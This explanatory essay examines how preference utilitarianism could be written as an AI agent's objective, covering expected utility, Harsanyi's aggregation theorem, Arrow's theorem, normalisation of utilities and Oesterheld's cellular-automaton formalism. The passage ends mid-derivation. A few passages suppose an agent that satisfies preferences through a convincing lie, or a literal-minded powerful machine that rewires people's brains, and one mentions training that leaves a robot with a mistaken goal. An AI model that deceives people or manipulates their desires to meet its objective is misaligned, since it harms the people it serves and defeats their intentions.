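# Giving an artificial agent a formal ethical objective: the case of preference utilitarianism

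## What does it mean to give an agent an ethical theory as its goal?

Preference utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one that satisfies preferences most, summed over everyone who counts. Like other forms of utilitarianism, it ranks outcomes and judges actions by the outcomes they bring about. Computer scientists often describe an artificial agent (a program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them) as having a ranking of outcomes and choosing the action that does best by it. So a designer could, in principle, take the ranking from moral philosophy and make it the agent's goal.

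In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (first published online in *Synthese* in 2015), Oesterheld (2018) wrote preference utilitarianism as a formula, partly with its use as an artificial agent's goal in mind. He thinks such a formula could in theory serve as the specification for an artificial intelligence, though nobody can apply his version yet.

### Choosing by expected utility

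A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for preferred outcomes. An agent seldom knows for certain which outcome an action will bring, so it has to work with probabilities. For each action it multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

where a is the action, o runs over the outcomes and u is the utility function. The total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

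Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, works through a case with two actions. A police robot sees a hitman aim a gun at a victim, and it can shoot the hitman or hold its fire. Each of the two people may end up dead, wounded or unharmed, which makes nine outcomes. Hibbard gives 1.0 to the outcome in which both are unharmed and 0 to the one in which both die, and in between he lets the victim's fate count for four times as much as the hitman's. Seven of the nine outcomes have some chance of happening:

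| Outcome | Utility | Probability if the robot shoots | Probability if it holds fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hitman dead, victim unharmed | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Hitman wounded, victim unharmed | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Hitman wounded, victim wounded | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Hitman wounded, victim dead | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Both unharmed | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Hitman unharmed, victim wounded | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
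| Hitman unharmed, victim dead | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.70 |

Holding fire comes to 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.36. The same calculation gives 0.764 for shooting, so the robot shoots.

The ethical judgements in this calculation are all in the utility column. A designer who thinks that both lives should count equally might score each person 0 if dead, 0.25 if wounded and 0.5 if unharmed. With the probabilities unchanged, shooting now has an expected utility of 0.5525 and holding fire has 0.60, so the robot holds fire and lets the hitman shoot. The rule "maximise expected utility" can be applied to either table, so a moral theory has to supply the utilities if it is to serve as the agent's goal.

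Hibbard prefers numerical utility functions to rules because rules can conflict. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. If a robot could protect one person by shooting another, it would break this law by shooting and probably also by not shooting. A utility function can express the preferences behind a set of rules and still give an answer when the rules conflict.

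### Where the numbers come from

Suppose a graduate prefers a job in Lisbon to one in Leeds, and a job in Leeds to no job. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ordering, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because only the order of the numbers matters. Economists call this ordinal utility. It leaves out whether the graduate considers Leeds nearly as good as Lisbon or barely better than unemployment.

We can measure how strong her preferences are by offering her a choice between Leeds for certain and a lottery with some chance of Lisbon and otherwise no job, then varying the chance until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that takes a 90 per cent chance of Lisbon, Leeds has a utility of 0.9 on a scale where Lisbon is 1 and no job is 0. If a 20 per cent chance is enough, Leeds has a utility of 0.2. She ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, but the strength of her preferences is very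 different. Numbers that represent this strength as well as the order are called cardinal utilities.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s when this works. Hibbard sets out their four conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as K, and M at least as good as L, then M is at least as good as K.
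- Continuity: if L ranks between K and M, some gamble between K and M is exactly as good as L. (The question about Leeds relied on this.)
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a choice, at the same odds, leaves her choice as it was.

If her preferences meet all four, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as she does. Real people don't reliably meet them. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) cites research going back to the 1950s on how incoherent individual preferences can be. So a utility function for a real person is already something of an idealisation.

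The theorem also fixes the utility function only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, which is a serious limit for a theory that adds up different people's utilities. As Oesterheld notes, a function u and its double 2u represent the same preferences, but in a sum over several people 2u counts twice as much. Lotteries show how much the graduate wants Lisbon compared with the other things she wants, but not whether she wants it more than her brother wants his own first choice. That would take an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one being's gain in utility is larger or smaller than another's. Oesterheld says that he ignores the problem, or hopes that treating everyone's utility function by the same fair procedure will be enough. The problem arises for anyone who wants to add utilities, including those who rely on the economist John Harsanyi's theorem in favour of such sums.

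### Preferences or happiness

In Jeremy Bentham's original, hedonistic utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and what people want matters only so far as it affects how they feel. Hedonistic and preference utilitarianism usually recommend the same thing. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, guesses that his own selfish preferences match his hedonic interests about 90 per cent of the time.

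One of his cases shows how hedonistic and preference utilitarianism can disagree. A visitor is alone in a friend's living room while she takes a shower, and on the shelf is her diary, with a note asking people not to read it. Suppose the visitor is certain that nobody will ever find out, and that reading it won't change the friendship or his later behaviour. Then reading it makes nobody feel worse, and a hedonistic utilitarian who judges acts one by one may see nothing wrong. A preference utilitarian who takes wishes about the outside world at face value does count the act against him, because his friend wanted the diary to stay unread, and reading it frustrates that preference even if she never finds out.

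Many people find it odd that an event someone never experiences could make her worse off, and odder still if she is dead. Tomasik leans towards counting preferences about such events but isn't completely sure. If a preference counted as satisfied whenever the person believed it was, an agent could satisfy it with a convincing lie, which would often be easier than doing what the person wanted. This problem is more serious for a machine than for a houseguest. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore define desire satisfaction as the desired thing happening, not just the person thinking it has. Oesterheld makes the same choice in his mathematics by defining utility functions over histories. A history is the complete course of a world through all its time steps, so it includes what happened to the diary.

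### Why a formula

Oesterheld's first complaint about sentences like "Satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible" is that no engineer could implement them. The sentence doesn't specify which things have preferences, how to find out what those preferences are, or what to do when they conflict, and an engineer would need all three to write the program.

Oesterheld also wants ethics to be open to the methods of science and engineering, which answer formally described questions and solve well-specified tasks. "How do we make the world better?" is not precise enough for those methods. Once the theory is a formula, a mathematician can ask whether the sum converges, whether any machine could compute it, or whether a class of trivial beings with trivial wants dominates the total. Oesterheld raises these questions about his own formula and concludes that no machine could compute it. That makes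 the formula hard to check against intuition, so he can't settle whether trivial beings would dominate, and he allows that he may have to revise or drop his proposal.

The remaining reason is that writing a theory down formally can reveal disagreements between people. Two philosophers could both endorse the sentence about satisfying everyone's preferences for years without noticing that only one of them thinks the diary matters. They would discover the disagreement when they had to write down whether u takes as its input the whole history of the world or only the friend's state of mind.

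Economists wrote utilitarian formulas long before Oesterheld, but they started from a given list of people with given utility functions. Oesterheld aims to derive both the list and the functions from a purely physical description of the world.

### Stating an objective, instilling it and acting on it

To give an agent an objective, someone has to write it down and get the system to have it, and the system then has to act well on it. Each of these can fail separately. Hibbard's table might be right while the robot's training leaves it with a different goal, such as "shoot whoever is holding a gun", which produces the same behaviour as long as only hitmen hold guns. Or the robot might have the right table but get the probabilities wrong because it mistakes a toy for a pistol. What follows is mainly about how to write the objective down.

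Today's language models get their aims differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on removing bias from language models, describes this method as the de facto standard. Constitutional AI, a variant introduced by the AI company Anthropic, replaces many of the human comparisons with a written list of principles. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the model criticises and revises its own drafts against the list, and a feedback model then judges pairs of responses by the same principles. These principles tend to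 have more content than the instructions people work from in RLHF, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes as typically thin, and they bring in the designers' own preferences. The reward model is the nearest thing here to a utility function, but it scores text, whereas Oesterheld's functions score histories of the world, and the preferences behind it are those of the people who compared the outputs.

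The large developers do not seem to want a moral theory as their models' goal either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the document that describes how its models should behave, states that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The models should follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI argues that if models decided which instructions to obey by a view of what is good for society, the company would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, puts judgement ahead of strict rules in most matters and emphasises ethical practice over ethical theorising. A commentator at Lawfare reads it as Aristotelian virtue ethics. Both companies concede that their models may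 not behave as their documents describe.

Even so, OpenAI's account supports part of Oesterheld's case. Its staff found they could often reach real consensus once they had written the trade-offs down precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. They did this in English, which suggests that some of the benefit he hoped for from formality doesn't require a formula.

### What stays open

A designer who wanted to use preference utilitarianism anyway would face the problem of specification, which is to find a formula that expresses what the designer means. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a machine of enormous power that takes its instructions literally. Told to maximise the satisfaction of human desires, it might rewire people's brains so that they want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. That would be easier than building a utopia around the desires people have now, which conflict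 within one person and between people. Their 2012 thought experiment assumes both the power and the literalness, so it is poor evidence about what any actual system will do. But it shows that "satisfy preferences" leaves open whether the agent may change the preferences first.

The agent also has to learn what people want, and people may have reason to mislead it. Say Ana would gain 6 units of utility from a tree on a shared lawn and Ben would lose 5. An agent that adds up their reports will plant the tree if both are honest. But if Ben claims he would lose 10, the agent won't plant it, and Ana's best reply is to exaggerate too.

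Somebody also has to decide whose preferences go into the sum. A thermostat set to 22.5 degrees behaves a little as if it wanted the room at that temperature. Tomasik is willing to give this "preference" an extremely small weight, though he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds. But because the theory adds preferences together, any weight above zero means that some number of thermostats would outweigh the mouse.

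## How can many people's preferences be added into one objective?

Preference utilitarians add people's utilities together, but a group can combine its members' preferences in other ways, such as voting or choosing whatever is best for the person who would end up worst off. The best-known argument for adding is in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He argued that anyone who accepts three premises has to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

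### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and someone who ranks outcomes on their behalf. That could be a government or a machine, but economists usually just say "society". The premises are:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries obey the expected-utility axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence).
- Society's ranking of the same lotteries obeys them too.
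- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that there is a weight for each person such that society ranks outcomes by

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u₁ is the first person's utility function, w₁ is the first person's weight, and so on. A formula like this, which turns many individuals' utilities into one ranking of outcomes, is a social welfare function.

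An example with concert tickets shows where the addition comes from. Suppose Mia and Tom each have a utility of 1 with a ticket and 0 without one, and neither cares whether the other goes. Society's own utility is 0 if nobody gets a ticket. Now compare two lotteries. In one, a coin toss decides which of them gets the only ticket. In the other, the toss decides whether both get tickets or neither does. Mia has a half chance of a ticket either way, and so does Tom, so both are indifferent. Society then has to be indifferent as well, and since it goes by expected utility,

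½U(only Mia) + ½U(only Tom) = ½U(both) + ½U(neither)

U(neither) is 0, so U(both) = U(only Mia) + U(only Tom). Nobody assumed that society adds things up, but it has to.

The general proof works the same way. Pareto indifference means that society's utility for a lottery can depend only on the list of everyone's expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries mixes their lists, and society's utilities for them, in the same proportions. Only a weighted sum of the individual utilities behaves like this, perhaps with an added constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The version in *Measure of Morality* (2025) also assumes that there is an outcome for every combination of individual utilities. The tickets supplied the combinations needed for two people, but when there are too few outcomes, more than one set of weights can fit the same ranking.

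So far a weight could be zero or negative. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves therefore replaces Pareto indifference with a stronger condition that makes all the weights positive. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, society has to rank it at least as high, and if it is also better for someone, society has to prefer it.

People who care about equality have a reason to reject even the weaker condition. If Mia and Tom toss a coin for a single ticket, one of them always ends up with less. If the toss instead decides whether both get a ticket or neither does, they always end up equal. An egalitarian might prefer the second lottery, although neither Mia nor Tom does.

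The premise that society maximises expected utility is also open to doubt, and Greaves cites the economists Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen among its critics. Suppose there is one ticket, and society considers it equally good for Mia or Tom to have it. The independence axiom then requires society to be indifferent between giving Mia the ticket and tossing a coin for it. Many people would say the coin toss is fairer. A defender of the premise can reply that "Mia gets the ticket after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Mia gets the ticket", but then society's utility depends on more than who ends up with what.

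Small departures from the premises might not matter much. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if society violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its ranking stays close to a weighted sum. This won't satisfy committed egalitarians, because their views violate the condition by more than a slight amount.

The premises don't determine the weights. Society could set U(only Mia) to 3 and U(only Tom) to 1 and still meet all the conditions, including the stronger one. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) start from this problem and look for further axioms that would fix the weights. Requiring equal weights doesn't help. Since u and 2u represent the same preferences, "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone has chosen a scale for each person.

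### Does the sum measure welfare?

Sen and another economist, John Weymark, raised a different objection. The utilities in the theorem come from people's choices among lotteries and needn't be proportional to how well those people's lives go.

Suppose welfare could be measured independently of people's choices, on a scale from 0 to 100, and two people are so cautious that their choices among lotteries fit the square root of their welfare. Each would take a certain 36 over a coin toss between 100 and 0, because 36 has a utility of 6 and the toss has an expected utility of 5. Society must either give both of them 36 or toss a coin to decide who gets 100 and who gets 0. A utilitarian who wants the most welfare would toss the coin, because it produces a total of 100 rather than 72, even though both people prefer the equal division. With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula favours the equal division,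 because the lottery-based utilities add up to 12 for that option and 10 for the toss.

Harsanyi replied that Sen would be using these utilities to evaluate policies while refusing to call them welfare, which he described as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right anyway. She compares the dispute to an argument about whether one cubic package is "twice as big" as another. Everyone can agree on which is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She suggests that "well-being" was similarly indefinite when the early utilitarians used it. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning rather than confusing two quantities, and on that meaning his theorem supports utilitarianism, though only the weighted kind.

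Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi more formally. They take as given a utilitarian ranking of risk-free options by the sum of individual utilities, then show that any observer who meets the theorem's conditions evaluates social states by a weighted version of that sum. The two sums disagree in my example of the two cautious people, so the result must depend on assumptions that exclude such people, and Sen could ask why we should accept those assumptions.

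The objection seems less serious for preference utilitarianism than for a theory about welfare. Both people in the example want the certain 36, and a machine that exists to satisfy preferences has no obvious reason to overrule their caution. It still needs a way to weigh one person's preferences against another's, and neither Greaves's reply nor Fleurbaey and Mongin's provides one.

### Arrow's theorem

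Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which he published in 1950, is often cited as proof that no satisfactory way of combining preferences exists. But Arrow allowed himself much less information than a utilitarian uses. His rule receives only each person's ranking of the options, with nothing about how strong the preferences are or how one person's compare with another's. He asked for a rule that meets these conditions for every possible combination of rankings:

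- Society's ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does society.
- No single person is a dictator, whose preferences always become society's.
- Society's choice from a menu of options doesn't depend on anyone's preferences about options outside the menu. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With three or more options, no rule meets all of these conditions. Majority voting, for example, can violate transitivity. If one person ranks x above y above z, a second ranks y above z above x, and a third ranks z above x above y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

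The independence condition leaves out how much is at stake for each person, as shown by an example that Peitler and Schlag take from the economist David Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y, and the fifth prefers y. Going by rankings alone, most people would choose x. But then we learn that the four get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. Now y is obviously better, although nobody's ranking has changed.

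We can see how much the illness matters by comparing it with other possible outcomes, such as one of the healthy children dying. But those outcomes aren't among the available options, so Arrow's condition rules out using them. Peitler and Schlag show that, with somewhat stronger versions of Arrow's other conditions, the impossibility remains even if we know everyone's full preferences over lotteries, because lottery-based utilities still can't be compared between people.

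Harsanyi avoids the impossibility by considering one group of people whose preferences are fixed, and he shows what society's ranking must look like for them. His theorem doesn't restrict how this ranking would change if people wanted different things, so the weights could be different for each set of preferences. An agent that serves real people would need a rule for setting the weights.

### How the weights change the winner

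Say Ann, Ben and Cy are planning a holiday together and can go to the coast (A), a city (B) or the mountains (C). The numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Cy | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Total with Ben's numbers doubled | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Total with Ben's numbers multiplied by 4 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

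With the original numbers, they go to the coast. If we double Ben's numbers they go to the city, and if we multiply them by 4 they go to the mountains. Ben's preferences are the same in all three cases, including his preferences among lotteries. They go to the coast when the multiplier is below about 1.29, and to the mountains when it is above about 3.67.

Adding a constant to Ben's numbers wouldn't change the choice, because it would raise all three totals equally. So to choose by the sum, we need to know how Ben's gain from going to the mountains instead of the coast compares with Ann's loss, but not whether he is happier than she is overall. Any choice of multiplier, including leaving it at 1, amounts to an interpersonal comparison.

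### Putting everyone on the same scale

One way to put people's utilities on a common scale is normalisation, which rescales each utility function by the same rule before adding them up. The simplest rule gives each person's worst option a 0 and best option a 1. Oesterheld mentions this possibility in a footnote, citing a 1959 paper by the mathematician John Isbell. Rescaling this way would also keep infinite utilities out of his sum. Ann, Ben and Cy's utilities are already on this scale, so adding them up selects the coast.

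But suppose that someone now adds a cruise (D) to the list. For Ann and Cy, the cruise is as far below the mountains as the mountains are below the coast. Ben likes it exactly as little as the coast. The new bottom of the scale squeezes Ann's and Cy's other numbers together, while Ben's stay where they were:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
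| Cy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.0 | 0 |

Now they go to the city. Nobody wants the cruise, and nobody has changed their mind about the other options, but Ann and Cy have less influence because they dread the cruise, which was never going to be chosen.

Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a similar example with costs in *Welfarist Control Design*, a guide for engineers who automate the sharing of resources. In their example, changing only the costs of a third option breaks a tie between the other two. They consider this a serious defect, since anyone who can alter an irrelevant option's score can change the result.

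Peitler and Schlag defend normalisation. They argue that other options provide context, which we need to reach the right answer in the kindergarten. They weaken Arrow's independence requirement rather than drop it, allowing a rule to ignore an option only if each person is indifferent between it and some remaining option or lottery over remaining options. The cruise can't be ignored, because nothing else on the list is as bad for Ann. If there are enough conceivable options (at least ten for a group of three), their axioms lead to a sum of utilities on a 0–1 scale.

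They get two such rules, depending on which of Arrow's demands they relax. One sets the ends of each person's scale using only the options on the menu, and the other uses all the options that could conceivably arise. In the kindergarten, the menu contains only x and y, so under the first rule each child gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other. This amounts to a majority vote, which the sick child loses by four to one.

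The rule that uses all conceivable options does much better. If the scale runs from a child's own death to 1,001 toys, a healthy child might value 1,000 toys at 0.999. The four healthy children together then lose 0.004 under y, and the sick child gains nearly 1. But applying this rule requires knowing the best and worst things that could conceivably happen to each person, which is very demanding when the agent's utility functions cover whole histories of the world. The rule also gives someone with one overwhelming fear less influence over everything else, as happened to Ann once the cruise was on the list.

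Another proposal is to give everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely the numbers spread around their average. Variance depends on all of a person's numbers, not just the highest and lowest. In the holiday case, the coast still wins with three options, and the city still wins once we add the cruise.

Equal variance also has a problem, because it can give someone more weight just for liking fewer of the options. Suppose there are 100 options. Dee wants one and is indifferent among the other 99, while Eve likes half of them and dislikes the other half. To give both the same variance, we have to make the gap between Dee's favourite and the rest about five times as large as the gap between the options Eve likes and those she dislikes. The organiser could also change these weights by splitting one option into several nearly identical ones, for example by listing every hotel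 on the coast separately.

### Asking an impartial observer

In a second argument, which Greaves discusses alongside the aggregation theorem, Harsanyi imagines an observer who has an equal chance of turning out to be any member of society and must choose between outcomes without knowing which. He argues that if she maximises expected utility, she will rank outcomes by a sum of the members' utilities.

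To do this for the holiday, the observer has to compare being Ann on the coast with being Ben in the mountains. If she judges that Ben's gain from going to the mountains instead of the coast is twice Ann's loss, she picks the city. A second observer might judge that Ben's gain is four times Ann's loss and pick the mountains. Neither favours Ben in the ordinary sense, since each has an equal chance of being Ann, Ben or Cy. They disagree only about how much going to the mountains matters to Ben, and the argument gives no way to decide which observer is right.

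The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he thought they would choose whatever is best for the worst-off person. If we take the first table at face value, the lowest number is 0 for the coast, 0.5 for the city and 0 for the mountains, so his rule picks the city. His rule also needs interpersonal comparisons, but to identify who is worst off, whereas utilitarianism only needs them to determine who gains or loses more.

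Some economists think these comparisons are less mysterious than they seem. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends them on grounds of both common sense and theory. It uses an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. If we treat that increase as the same amount of utility for everyone, we have a common unit. Oddly, though, a person who notices finer differences would then count for more over the same range of experience. The unit also measures happiness rather than preference satisfaction, so it would miss the friend's wish that nobody read her diary.

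### The utility monster

Even honest comparisons of people's utility might lead to a conclusion that most people would reject. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more utility from any resource than others lose by giving it up. Maximizing total utility would mean giving the monster everything. In his slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell lists utility monsters among the issues that arise when one robot serves many people.

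The holiday example shows how easily such a being's preferences can outweigh everyone else's. Suppose we multiply Ben's original numbers by 1,000, and everyone else in the group feels as Ann does. The group will go to the mountains unless there are more than 500 people like Ann, and it will go to the coast only if there are more than 1,750. In between, it will go to the city. One could object that we can't really imagine wanting anything a thousand times as much as Ann does, so we shouldn't put much weight on our intuitions about the case. I think this objection has some force, but a machine that maximises the sum would use Ben's numbers whether or not anyone could imagine a preference that strong.

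A 0–1 scale deals with the utility monster by giving it the same range as everyone else, but it also gives that range to a being with hardly any preferences. A thermostat gets a 1 when the room is at the set temperature and a 0 at its worst temperature. If we count it as having preferences, that difference matters as much as the difference between the best and worst lives a human could have. To avoid this, we would have to give the thermostat a smaller weight or leave it out of the sum, and nothing about the scale justifies either change. Digital minds with very strong preferences would make the choice of scale more urgent.

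Reinforcement learning from human feedback has nearly the opposite problem, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025). In *The Sign Estimator*, they show that the usual way of fitting a reward model gives too little weight to people with strong preferences. In one of their examples, 70 per cent of people slightly prefer one output and the other 30 per cent strongly prefer another. Suppose the majority's favourite would give each person in the majority 1 more unit of utility than the alternative, and each person in the minority 4 fewer. Choosing it would lower average utility by 0.5. In the standard model of noisy choices, people in the majority would pick their favourite about 73 per cent of the time, and people in the minority would pick theirs about 98 per cent of the time. The majority's favourite would get about 52 per cent of all choices, so the reward model would score it higher.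 It would still get just over half if each person in the minority stood to lose 1,000 units, because they can't pick their own favourite more than 100 per cent of the time.

This method also makes an interpersonal comparison, although nobody has to state it. It measures the strength of a preference by how consistently a person chooses, so a careful annotator appears to care more than a careless one. Aouad and colleagues propose a different way of fitting the model, which reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 per cent in a test on simulated people. Their guarantee assumes that preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. That isn't true in the 70/30 example, where the new method would make the same mistake because it favours whichever output gets more than half of the choices.

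### When people's beliefs differ

In the holiday example, Ann, Ben and Cy agree about what each destination is like. But people who share a machine may disagree about facts as well as about what they want, and then a sum of their preferences with fixed weights can leave all of them worse off in their own judgment. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives this result, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates it with a cake.

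Alice and Bob own a robot that will either give a whole cake to one of them or split it in half. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. They haven't seen the cake yet. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it is red and a 10 per cent chance that it is green, and Bob thinks the reverse. Neither cares about the colour.

If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, in effect a bet on the cake's color, to an even split, although at least one of them must be wrong about the odds.

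A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the cake is worth 30r, giving it to Bob is worth 30(1 − r), and splitting it is worth 20. So whatever the colour, Alice gets the whole cake if r is above 2/3, Bob gets it if r is below 1/3, and they share it if r is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but then one person can expect at most 20.

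Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, give the general rule. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan would be better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs. To follow such a plan, the robot has to judge how well an action serves Alice by using Alice's beliefs, and likewise for Bob. It also has to multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that this person gave to what the robot has since observed:

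current weight of person j ∝ starting weight of j × P_j(observations)

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Alice's weight is now above 2/3, so she gets the cake. If Alice and Bob had agreed about the odds, their weights would have stayed the same, and the rule would have been the same as Harsanyi's fixed sum.

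Desai and colleagues tested this in a simple simulation in which an agent walks across a frozen lake. One person wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that its moves always succeed. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 20 per cent chance of going wrong. In a world where moves always succeed, the agent set off for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves, a run to which the second person's beliefs gave a probability of only about 17 per cent. In a world where moves could fail, the first move went wrong. The first person had given that a probability of zero, so their weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2. Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing person would see their prospects during each run, since someone who expects nothing more from the agent may stop cooperating. In the first world, the person who wanted goal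 2 stayed hopeful until the agent turned. In the second, the person who wanted goal 1 could tell at once that the agent would never get there.

This seems reasonable as a contract between two people who know that they disagree, but it is harder to accept as a moral principle. Both people want the deal when they sign it, and the theorem assumes that they know each other's beliefs and have no wish to revise their own. But Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their tastes, while their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. If that is right, Alice and Bob's shared preference for the bet is a weak reason to make it, since they like it only because their beliefs conflict. And if a patient believed a bad doctor's predictions, the rule would reduce her weight each time one of them turned out to be wrong, although she would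 need help just as much as before.

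## How can preferences be ascribed to parts of a physical world?

The example of Ann, Ben and Cy began with a table of utilities, but Oesterheld wants to start from a purely physical description of the world. He points out that in economics and game theory the players are outside the game, so no law of physics affects their thinking and nothing that happens to their bodies changes what they want. Real people and animals are made of the same matter as everything around them, and their brains obey the same physical laws. A blow to the head can change what they want.

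Oesterheld uses one formula to determine which objects matter morally and what each of them wants. He considers every object in the world, rather than picking out the agents in advance, and assesses how well each possible goal explains it. He relies on objects without goals making no difference to the total.

### A world made of cells

Oesterheld addresses this question in cellular automata rather than real physics. A cellular automaton is a toy world made of cells that change state step by step according to a fixed rule. The best known is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Its cells are the squares of an endless grid, and each is either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. These rules are enough to produce patterns that travel, collide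 and build other patterns.

Some scientists have suggested that our universe is a cellular automaton, but Oesterheld's argument doesn't depend on this. He chose cellular automata because they are easy to handle formally and because our everyday moral intuitions barely apply to them. Nothing in a grid of live and dead cells looks like a person, so we can't assume we know which parts are agents.

His own definition is more general than Conway's game. A cellular system is a triple (C, S, d):

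- C is the set of cells. It can be infinite, as long as someone could number the cells 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- S is a finite set of states that a cell can be in, such as alive and dead.
- d is a rule that takes the state of the whole world at one time step and gives its state at the next.

The cells don't have to form a grid, and a cell's next state can depend on any other cells, however far away. A space is any finite set of cells. Oesterheld represents a physical object as a structure, which is the contents of a space at one time step. A history gives the state of the whole world at each of infinitely many time steps.

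A structure can occupy any non-empty space, even if the result isn't a sensible object. A world with only three cells, a, b and c, has seven non-empty spaces: three single cells, three pairs and the whole world. The pair a and c counts even if b lies between them. If our world were a cellular system, a cat would be a structure, and so would the left half of the cat, or the cat together with a doorknob in the next street.

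### Working backwards from an object to a goal

To find out what a very odd organism wants, Oesterheld suggests putting it in different environments and watching what it does to them. If it increases the same quantity in all of them, that quantity may be part of what it wants. But some quantities, such as entropy (roughly, the amount of disorder), increase almost everywhere with or without the organism, so we wouldn't conclude that it wants more of them. We would also be suspicious of a very contrived goal, such as making exactly the movements it has just made.

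This approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's make-up. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. We use the physical stance for a falling stone and the intentional stance for a chess opponent. Dennett uses a thing's goals to predict its behaviour, whereas Oesterheld starts with the object and infers its goals.

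Oesterheld wants to calculate the probability that a utility function u is the goal of a given structure. But a purely physical world contains only the structure, with no further fact about its "true intentions", so it isn't obvious what this probability would refer to. He therefore treats "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "maximising u was the goal of someone who chose this structure". No one needs to have actually chosen it, but imagining that someone did turns the question into an ordinary statistical problem, like guessing from the shape of an unfamiliar tool what its maker wanted it for.

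Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

where str@i means that structure str exists at time step i. The result is the posterior weight of u for that structure, and it depends on three quantities.

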